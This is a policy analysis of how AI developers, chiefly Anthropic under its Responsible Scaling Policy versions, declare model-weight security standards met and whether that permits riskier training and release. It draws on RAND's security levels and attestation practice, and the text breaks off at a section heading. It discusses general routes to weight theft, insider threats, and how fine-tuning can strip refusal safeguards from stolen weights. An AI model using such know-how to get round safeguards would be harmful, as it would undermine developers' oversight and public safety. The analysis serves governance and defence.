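# Security declarations in frontier safety frameworks and whether they lead to riskier AI development

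## What it means to declare model weights secure

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that match dangerous capabilities to required protections. One of those protections is security against theft of the model itself. A company makes a security declaration when it states that it has reached the level of security its framework requires. The declaration can allow the company to train or release a more capable model. People disagree about whether declarations lead companies to take risks they would otherwise have put off, and whether the security protects against those risks.

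### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model consists of these weights and its architecture, a fixed arrangement of calculations. Nearly everything that was expensive to produce is in the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids these costs. To use the model, the thief still needs hardware, which costs an estimated less than half a cent to run per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). The thief also needs the architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be possible to work out from them.

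A thief who takes the weights also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Ordinary customers use a model through the developer's service, where the developer can filter inputs and outputs, log use, and close accounts. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in its work on openly released models that running weights locally limits the monitoring of use and misuse. Stolen weights still carry the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can probably remove such safeguards easily.

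Nobody can recall model weights once they leak. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets. They fill terabytes, so moving them takes time and leaves traces, and few people need to read the whole file. An architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorise it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up on the research ideas behind models, contrasts weights with these ideas, which are scattered across code, documents and people. A short conversation can be enough to pass one on. A declaration that weights are secure does not cover those ideas.

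### Thresholds and standards

A thief can do more harm with a more capable model. Frameworks therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which existing protection is no longer enough, and attach a security standard to each. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, has deployment standards to protect against people who misuse the model through the service and security standards to protect against people who try to steal it. The deployment standards do little good without the security standards, because someone who steals the model can use it outside the service.

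One threshold in that policy concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The policy then requires both the deployment and the security standard of the third level, ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3"). Another threshold is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that crosses this one requires the ASL-3 Security Standard but not the deployment standard, plus a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI development, the policy requires at least protection against theft by states.

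Which attackers a security standard should stop depends partly on who would gain from stealing the model. A model that can guide a science graduate through a weapons project would be very useful to a terrorist group without experts, but much less useful to a state that already runs a weapons programme. For this reason, Anthropic designed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which it declared met in May 2025, mainly to stop non-state attackers.

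### RAND's five levels

RAND gave developers a common way to grade security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to get at weights (from password guessing to bribery to armed break-in), and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level at which an attacker could realistically use the method it blocks, and each level includes the countermeasures from the levels below it. The table lists the attacker for each level, alongside the ASL-3 Security Standard.

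| RAND level | Attacker the level should stop | Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and "spray and pray" attacks on nobody in particular | In scope |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | In scope |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Mostly in scope; insiders with access to weight-processing systems are out |
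| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Out of scope where the operation specifically targets Anthropic |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Out of scope |

The third column is only a rough placement, because ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards and a company could meet either without meeting the other. RAND makes reducing insider risk a key goal of SL3, including risk from employees with authorised access to the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 covers employees but excludes sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. ASL-3 also covers state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, which RAND does not list at SL3. RAND attaches a list of concrete measures to each level, whereas Anthropic sets criteria for a security programme and names RAND's report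 among several pieces of guidance to follow where appropriate.

RAND called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

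An SL3 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, and someone could plausibly claim that an SL5 system would thwart most of its attackers. Every level leaves some residual theft risk, the chance that a thief succeeds despite the protections. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, so when many groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score for any one of them.

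Moving up a level is hard. RAND's benchmarks require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and in 2024 RAND judged that no one could reach SL5. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives a sense of the gap between SL3 and SL4. It presents a scheme meant to increase the time a thief needs to smuggle weights out unnoticed from minutes or hours to days or years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centres at the top level.

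The ASL-3 test is rather loose. Anthropic asks whether its measures make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", but doesn't quantify "highly" or "most". An outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored Anthropic at 10% on whether its thresholds have quantitative containment targets. It found only a vague estimate of the resources the company should devote to the task.

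### Who makes the statement

Whatever the standard, it matters who vouches that a company has met it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such checks, distinguishes between first, second and third parties.

- **The maker.** A manufacturer tests its own pots and states in writing that they meet an electrical safety standard. Hiring a consultant does not change the category if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. A developer's security declaration belongs here.
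- **The customer or partner.** A hotel chain that plans to buy a thousand pots has its own engineer test a sample first. ANSI's Standards Portal recommends such testing where the buyer demands it or needs facts to go on. ISO/IEC also puts regulators here, since they act for the people who use the product.
- **The independent examiner.** A laboratory with no tie to the maker and no wish to own a coffee pot certifies the model. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, give the ENERGY STAR efficiency label as an example. It relies on independent certifiers to keep consumers' trust.

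The word "attestation" has two meanings. In standards work, it covers any formal statement, after a review, that something meets its requirements, so a maker's own declaration is a "first-party attestation". Auditors use the word more narrowly. Under *Attest Engagements*, a standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, an independent accountant reports on a matter, or on a claim about it, for which somebody else is responsible. The narrower sense is the useful one here because it separates a company's statement about itself from an outsider's assessment. Even an independent attestation does not by itself carry any legal guarantee, according to the IEC, one of the two bodies behind the international vocabulary.

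Auditors also need clear criteria. The PCAOB tells them to decline work when the criteria are so vague that competent people would not reach reasonably consistent results. "Highly protected against most attackers" would probably fail that test, so an examiner would first have to break it down into specific controls and check those.

A company's own declaration can still have value. According to Carnahan and Phelps, people generally rely on a seller's declaration when a failure would do little harm, when the seller faces suitable penalties, or when bad products can be taken off the market. Theft of a dangerous model's weights could do great harm, and the weights cannot be recalled. Whether penalties exist depends on the law. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly tell outsiders everything about their defences, and a full public account would help attackers. This is a reason to have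 the defences examined confidentially, and it also explains why the public sees so little.

### The worry in three claims

The complaint that security declarations encourage risky AI development bundles together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A security declaration can cause a company to take a riskier step. The company trains or releases a model because it has declared a standard met, and would otherwise have waited or not gone ahead. This report calls this the licensing effect. A release a week after a declaration isn't enough to show the effect, since the company may have set the date long before and rushed the security work to meet it. People who feel better protected sometimes take more risk, which researchers call risk compensation, but a company could also take the step without feeling safer, because its own rules now allow it.

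**The protection does not cover the added risk.** Carnahan and Phelps's coffee pot example illustrates this, since a standard that covers only the cord is no evidence that the heating element is safe. Likewise, security against criminal hackers may leave the weights open to an intelligence service, and weight security does not stop customers from misusing the model through normal access. Protection can also improve by less than the potential harm grows. As a hypothetical example, if better security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 4% to 2%, but the company then trains a model that would do three times as much harm if stolen, the expected harm from theft rises by half.

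The claim that nobody independent has checked a company's security is about how much outsiders can know. Even if it is true, the protection may be excellent.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A company might release a model on the basis of an unchecked declaration even though its weights were well protected. It might also pass a strict audit against a standard that ignores the most likely attackers. The worry is most serious when a declaration led a company to move ahead sooner and its protection fell short. Without a check, nobody outside the company then learns of the shortfall in time.

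### The case for permission

The opposing view is that frameworks are meant to let companies proceed under some conditions, since a framework that never did so would be a ban. When a city grants an occupancy permit, people move into the building, and nobody takes this as a sign that the permit system has failed. On this view, evidence that a declaration led to a release would show only that the rule worked as written. Anthropic defends its policy in these terms. It argues that safeguards should be proportional to the risk, so that the strictest ones apply to the most dangerous models and other work can go on without needless delay. Its stated aim is to reduce risk to an acceptable level, not to the lowest possible level.

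The same policy also commits Anthropic to restricting deployment and further scaling if it cannot show that it has met the standard, and in the extreme case to deleting weights. A company that wants to release a model therefore has a commercial reason to pay for security, which may be stronger than any request from its security staff. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require about 5–10% of its employees to work in security or close to it. It seems unlikely that a company would commit that many employees to meeting a standard if doing so did not allow it to deploy or scale its models.

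Whether the framework raises or lowers expected harm also depends on what would have happened without it. In the invented example, expected harm is half again as high as it would be if the company had never trained the stronger model. But if the company or a competitor would have trained that model anyway, with the old 4% chance of theft, the framework halves expected harm. Much of the disagreement is about what companies would do without the rule, which is a factual question.

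Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not aim to protect against states that target the company, because Anthropic expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to their ability to do harm. If it does, guarding against those states at this stage would cost a great deal and prevent little harm.

This is a strong reply to the first claim taken alone, and it means that a declaration permitting something is not interesting in itself. The reply is weaker against the other two claims because it assumes the protection is adequate. For that to be true, the company must have set a standard high enough for the model it now wants to build, and then met it.

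## The rules that turn a met standard into permission

A security declaration affects AI development only if some decision depends on it. A permission rule creates this link by stating what a company may train or release once it has met a standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, tied permission to fixed standards. But the rewrite that replaced it in February 2026 leaves most decisions to a judgement about risks and benefits.

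### Showing that a model falls below the threshold

Under version 2.2, every Anthropic model starts at ASL-2, a baseline standard whose security requirements should stop most opportunistic attackers. A model stays there as long as Anthropic can show that it falls well short of every capability threshold. If the company can't show this, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", so the stricter rules can apply without proof that the model is dangerous.

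Anthropic's staff first check whether a model is notably more capable than the last fully tested one, and if it is, they test it fully. A fourfold rise in effective compute triggers a full test. This measure counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so a model with four times as much performs as though the developer had trained the older model with four times the computing power. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning, better prompting and similar improvements also trigger a full test. Anthropic uses a time limit for these improvements because it has no good way to measure what they add. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of making the policy work, can order a full test sooner.

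In the full test, staff map the most likely ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model and run experiments to see whether it has the necessary skills. They try to draw out its abilities using the tools and fine-tuning available to a realistic attacker, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. They also test versions without refusal training, since a thief could remove that training. Anthropic also leaves a safety margin in case someone steals the model in the following months and improves it. Staff therefore consider theft well before anyone assesses security.

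The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the evidence is good enough. If it is, Anthropic may release the model and continue training under the baseline standard. For a model just below a threshold, the officer may allow less than the usual fourfold increase before stronger measures are in place.

A company can therefore get permission by showing either that a model is too weak to need strong security or that its own security is strong enough. A company keen to go ahead might be too generous on either question. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report that Anthropic came to see a problem with its capability thresholds. Crossing one brought expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to announce that a model had done so.

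### Deciding that the standard is met

Once a model has crossed a threshold, or might have, Anthropic staff write a Safeguards Report on each standard the model must meet. For the security standard, the report has to identify the likely attackers and how they could reach the weights, show that controls are in line with recognised security frameworks, and explain how the weights stay safe on a partner's computers. The audit criterion requires Anthropic to "develop plans" for audits, so the company could meet the standard before an auditor had finished any work.

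The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision. They normally ask experts inside and outside the company for comments, mostly to improve later assessments. When the stakes are high, they will "likely" ask for them before deciding.

If the chief executive and the officer approve, they must share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company moves ahead, but neither body has to agree. The Trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The board's formal power is to approve changes to the policy's text. The chief executive and the officer also decide what the policy means where its wording is unintentionally ambiguous.

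Anthropic also requires a follow-up capability assessment to confirm that the model is far enough below the next thresholds, where ASL-3 would no longer be enough. One of these is the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources. The executives must reapprove the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year.

These steps rely heavily on two people, a specialist whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk and the head of a business that earns money from the models. An honest pair could apply the rule strictly, but outsiders would see little difference if they didn't.

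### What the permission covers

When the safeguards are in place and the follow-up assessment is done, section 4.3 of the policy lets Anthropic "proceed with deploying and training models above the Capability Threshold". Because "models" is plural, the permission extends beyond the model that prompted the assessment to later, more capable ones, as long as they stay far enough below the next thresholds and go through the regular tests. One declaration could therefore cover several generations of models.

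Training and release also have different conditions. A model over the weapons threshold must meet both the security and deployment standards before general release, but in footnote 13, Anthropic considers the security standard alone "sufficient to continue training".

This split is sensible because, of the two standards, only security helps while a model is in training. The model has no customers yet, so a misuse filter would have nothing to catch, but its weights already exist and a thief could copy them.

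The split works less well for dangers that come from inside the company. Security against outside thieves does little to stop an employee from misusing a new model, or a model from pursuing its own goals. Version 2.2 addresses employee misuse in its deployment standard, which covers employees as well as customers. For employees, it requires access controls and monitoring instead of the heavier tests for public products. A model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher also requires the written case about its goals. Footnote 13 doesn't mention that case, so it is unclear whether training could continue while staff were still writing it.

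The security standard controls training, which comes months before release, so a licensing effect would first appear as a longer or larger training run after a declaration. Outsiders rarely learn when a run starts or whether the company considered stopping it. They can see release dates, but a release also depends on the deployment standard, so its timing is weaker evidence of what the security declaration changed.

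### What happens when the standard is unmet

Section 6.2 applies when a model needs ASL-3 protection that Anthropic can't provide immediately. The company's first option is an interim measure that gives the same level of assurance but is quicker or simpler to set up. For security, Anthropic gives the example of moving the weights to a single-purpose, isolated network that meets the standard by itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve an interim measure, and they share their plan with the board and the Trust.

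If no interim measure is good enough, Anthropic has to delete the weights, the harshest penalty in the policy. Anthropic called this situation unlikely and expected that such restrictions "should rarely be necessary", since it could usually isolate the weights instead.

The third part of section 6.2 would probably be more burdensome in practice. Until the security standard is met, Anthropic may not train another model that is as capable as the one that needs protection. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, staff compare a new model's effective compute with that of the earlier model, and they have to pause when the new model reaches the same level. Locking away a finished model file is fairly easy, but pausing a large training run ties up expensive chips and many engineers, and gives competitors time to catch up.

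### One model, two outcomes

An invented example shows how much depends on the declaration. Suppose a company follows version 2.2 exactly. Its last fully tested model has an effective compute of 1, in arbitrary units. Its new model, Heron, has 5, which is more than four times as much, so the company tests Heron fully. The testers can't rule out that Heron would help a science graduate make a biological weapon, so the company treats it as over the threshold. The follow-up assessment finds Heron well short of the next threshold. Meanwhile, the company has started training a larger model, Osprey, which should eventually reach an effective compute of 20.

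*The standard is met.* In March, the two executives approve the security report. The misuse filters won't be ready until May, so Heron can't go on general release yet. Osprey's training continues past Heron's level because meeting the security standard is enough for that. In May, the executives approve the deployment report, and the company releases Heron. Osprey doesn't need a full test of its own until it reaches 20, four times Heron's level, unless six months of other improvements accumulate or the Responsible Scaling Officer asks for one.

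*The standard is unmet.* In March, the security team finds that a criminal group could reach the weights through a supplier's account. The company moves Heron's weights to an isolated network that meets the standard. It keeps training Osprey until the model reaches 5, then stops. Heron stays off the market unless the company finds an equally secure way to serve it. If the isolated network also had a serious flaw and no other measure were enough, the company would have to delete Heron.

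Osprey's growth from 5 to 20 and Heron's release therefore depend on the approval in March. These are the most that the declaration could have caused, and its real licensing effect may be much smaller. If the company would have fixed the supplier's account by April anyway, the declaration only brought both forward by a few weeks.

While Osprey is idle, the executives will want the account fixed quickly, but they also have a reason to accept a hasty fix or to decide that the account was never a serious problem. The same pressure produces both better security and more favorable reports about it, and nobody can tell from the rule alone which of the two they are getting.

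### Changing the standard

A company that can't meet its standard can also lower it. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text before it takes effect. Version 2.2 itself lowered the ASL-3 Security Standard by excluding more kinds of insider from the threats it covers.

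The policy also has an escape clause, in footnote 17, which applies if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own models would add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

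This clause became broader over time. Williams and Freund trace it to Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor acting so recklessly that imminent global catastrophe was likely. The second version, from October 2024, replaced the emergency with a far more ordinary condition, that a competitor lacks equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, although many people took the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

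So anyone who wants to know what a declaration caused has to consider these other options too. Without the declaration, the company in the example might have stopped Osprey, argued that Heron was harmless, or asked its board for a weaker standard.

### Version 3 removes the gate

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole scheme with version 3.0 of its policy. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that it couldn't meet the highest standards alone, and divided its safeguards into those it plans to adopt whatever others do and those it recommends for the whole industry. The old policy opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The new policy drops that commitment and the promise to pause that it implied.

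Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, recommends safeguards for the industry that can differ greatly from those Anthropic plans to adopt itself. For a model that could help a small, well-funded team make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, while Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. For a model that could automate AI research, it again recommends roughly SL4, while Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development, and publish what it finds. Version 2.2 would have required protection against states for a model that dramatically sped up AI development.

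At the lowest threshold, by contrast, Anthropic promises more than it recommends to the industry. For models that could help a science graduate make a known kind of weapon, it promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. For the industry, it recommends a strong argument that theft won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, and suggests "precautions against opportunistic theft". That wording is closer to its old baseline, ASL-2, than to ASL-3.

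Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic weakened its commitment to future protections but lowered none of those it already had. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to keep the promises it still makes unconditionally. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in its log of changes to the policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. That was already true, as the company acknowledged, and it doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

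### How Anthropic decides under version 3.4

Version 3.4 replaces the gate with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. For each type of threat, Anthropic has to describe the risk that remains after its safeguards. It also discusses whether it has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations, and whether its protections match them. It then explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so why.

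This last step, the risk-benefit determination, now serves the purpose the security standard used to serve, but it is a looser test. The ASL-3 criteria were vague, but they described something an engineer could look for. Version 3.4 sets no general level of risk above which Anthropic must stop and gives no method for weighing a small chance of catastrophe against, say, faster medical research, so two careful people could read the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

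The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide on the report and any plans that follow from it. They promptly inform the board and the Trust after approving a report. The procedure is stricter when Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already available. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Version 2.2 gave the Trust no such vote. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to raise the alarm and encourage regulation. However, Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, and the two executives have an obvious interest in the answer.

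The timing of assessments has changed too. Version 2.2 required one before a newly dangerous model could be released. Risk Reports are published on a schedule and needn't accompany any particular release. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly more risk than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish one. If it starts using a model internally between two reports, the next report covers how it made that decision. Anthropic can therefore publish its explanation after it has acted, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

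Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because a pause would have been a costly and believable sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubt that anyone will react as strongly to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release. They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models whose risks are too high. They later came to view it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They point out that a company that retains a promise to pause but intends to use the escape clause has a reason to claim that its extra risk is small even when it isn't. They would rather the company admitted that it might go ahead.

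The change gives Anthropic less reason to overstate its security, because in most cases no training run or release depends on the declaration. It also gives the company less reason to improve its security. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards by making them a requirement for training and launching new models.

Anthropic hopes to keep some of that pressure through its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on. One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways past its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records this as completed in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. Missing the target would have been embarrassing but wouldn't have stopped a training run.

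### The competitor conditions

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which are listed in Appendix A, part of the policy since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). They apply to "highly capable" models, and the bar is very high. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further.

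If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* the competitors at this level can make such an argument, it will also delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

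Neither promise applies when even one careless competitor is close behind, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are safe. This follows from the reasoning behind version 3, since Anthropic thinks pausing alone could do harm in that situation. But that is also when commercial pressure is strongest and a thief has the most to gain.

Anthropic would also struggle to find strong evidence about how well every competitor protects its weights, because companies keep the details of their security confidential. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. Under the old escape clause, the company began with strict safeguards and could lower them if others fell short, so the strict rule stood if it didn't know whether they had. Williams and Freund describe the new starting point as a lower level of safeguards,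 which rises if others match it or if Anthropic is clearly ahead. Without information about competitors, Anthropic stays at the lower level.

A further commitment in the appendix applies to models of any capability. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so. It won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

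The table compares the two versions. The first column describes a model at the weapons threshold that requires ASL-3.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| To continue training | Security standard met and judged sufficient for the model | Judgement that benefits justify risks |
| To use the model internally | Deployment standard, with access controls and monitoring | Same judgement, which a Risk Report may explain afterwards |
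| To release the model | Security and deployment standards, plus follow-up assessment | Same judgement, with ASL-3 protections kept in place for weapons risks |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two; board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| If security falls short | Interim measures, a pause in comparable training, or deletion of weights | Disclosure of the gap; delay under Appendix A or by choice |
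| Escape clause | Standards can fall if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | No promise to delay if a careless competitor is close |

These changes matter beyond Anthropic because other developers followed its example. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have one. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the same idea. Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied Anthropic's commitments may now retreat from them too, without adding anything like Risk Reports.

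### Pausing by choice

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a training run for security reasons. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay proactive and denied that any incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and was setting up computing systems designed to protect model weights better.

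The delay is evidence that a company may hold back even without a rule that ties training to a fixed security standard. Anthropic had said in April that it could pause, and it did so even though Amodei called the delays costly and the company had only just gone public. But a voluntary pause gives outsiders less to judge the company by than version 2.2 did. Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic would have made much the same decision under the old rule, but this time there will be no published standard to compare it with.

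Anthropic is also testing a time-based permission rule. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research to make future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the plan, adds that Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research during this period if it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Anyone with access to the company's records can easily check whether it waited. The waiting period gives researchers time to find problems but doesn't require them to fix any.

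Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants a law that, according to Mynavi News, would require developers to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before a general release. Government bodies or approved outsiders would test and audit the models. The authorities could block a model's training or deployment if it reached a certain level of capability without adequate security for that level.

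Such a law would restore the link between security and permission that Anthropic removed in February. It would apply to every frontier developer, which answers the objection about careless competitors, at least for those the law can reach. It would also let someone other than the developer's executives refuse permission. The authorities would still need a more precise standard than ASL-3 to enforce it.

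## How Anthropic came to declare its ASL-3 standard met

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying the ASL-3 standards to the model. It had released every earlier model under its baseline protections, so this was the first time it relied on the permission rule for models that might be over a capability threshold. The security standard it declared met was quite different from the one it published in 2023, and Anthropic had last changed it eight days before the release.

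### From named measures to named attackers

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to harden its security against non-state attackers and provide some defence against states, and it listed many of the measures it would take. Staff would keep an inventory of all the software they used, and servers would run only code with a valid cryptographic signature, which shows that nobody has tampered with it. Model weights would be kept in central, restricted storage, and employees would use them through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. Anthropic would also sweep its premises for intrusions, require more than one person's approval for sensitive actions, and set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that expose intruders who touch them. Anthropic called this list a summary and promised a fuller one once RAND had published its report on weight security. RAND published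 the report in May 2024, but the fuller list had not appeared by October, when Anthropic replaced the policy.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the company's new approach "more flexible and nuanced". The October 2024 policy introduced the test of being "highly protected" against most attackers and listed which attackers were in and out of scope. Four general criteria, on threat modelling, security frameworks, audits and partners' computers, replaced the earlier measures. The policy still mentioned encryption, access management and similar tools, but only as things Anthropic expected to use, so the company could drop one without breaking the policy. Anthropic published its more detailed plans separately and described them as non-binding.

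The rewrite made the standard clearer about what Anthropic had to defend against, but vaguer about how. Under the 2023 version, someone with access to the company could have checked whether it swept its offices, but could not have known how much defence against states would count as "some". The 2024 version made clear that Anthropic didn't have to stop a state that specifically targeted it, but no longer included a list of measures that an inspector could check.

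Anthropic had a reasonable case for using general criteria instead of a list of specific measures. In 2023 nobody knew which measures would matter, and a company that commits to a list may spend money on items that no longer help. The 2023 summary didn't include the limits on outbound traffic that Anthropic later presented as its most distinctive control. But someone has to judge whether a company has met general criteria, and in this case Anthropic's own executives did.

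| | September 2023 | October 2024 | 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Harden against non-state attackers | High protection against most attackers | Unchanged |
| Means | Named measures | Four general criteria | Unchanged |
| States | "Some defense" | Only broad, untargeted campaigns in scope | Unchanged |
| Insiders | A programme with multi-party controls | In scope, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | In scope only if they have no access to systems that process weights and can't request it |

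### A model that might need the standard

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the release, is the company's main account of its decision. Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only the baseline protections, but it had improved on some tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model even if testing hadn't yet shown that this was necessary. The company wanted the protections ready early, and it expected to find faults in them once they were running.

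Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on several of these tasks, including some on acquiring viruses. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, improved less and didn't come near the threshold.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold, so it presented the decision as a precaution and reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed the model was below it. Nine months later, the evidence was still unclear, and even a well-funded randomised trial had not given the company compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic adviser who led the drafting of version 3.

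Calling the decision a precaution fairly reflects what Anthropic knew about the model, but makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3, and under version 2.2 that conclusion made the standard, or an equally strong interim measure, compulsory. The date of the conclusion mattered because Anthropic changed the standard shortly before the release.

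### The insider footnote

The list of attackers in scope includes "internal employees", and a footnote specifies which ones. Under version 2.1 of the policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025, the only insiders explicitly out of scope were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May, Anthropic rewrote the footnote to exclude anyone a state has compromised and all sophisticated insiders, whom it defined by their access to systems that process weights. Only "basic" insiders, who neither have such access nor can request it, stayed in scope.

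Here, a thief counts as sophisticated if he has or can request access to systems that load the weights, whatever his level of skill. A junior researcher who knows little about computer security is sophisticated if he can request an afternoon on such a cluster, while a brilliant hacker in the accounts department who can't request access is basic. The new exclusion also applies to thieves who have no link to a foreign intelligence service. For example, the standard covered an employee with access who wanted to sell the weights to pay off a debt until 13 May, and the exclusion removed him from it the next day.

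In its log of policy changes, Anthropic described this as "a minor revision" that amended a footnote. That description would be easy to accept if only a few dozen carefully vetted people had access to the relevant systems, since a trusted person with legitimate access is among the hardest thieves for any organisation to stop. But if the exclusion covers much of the technical staff, it removes a large part of what Anthropic had promised about employees under the standard. Anthropic doesn't give a number in its definition or explain what counts as a system that processes weights.

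### What Anthropic had built

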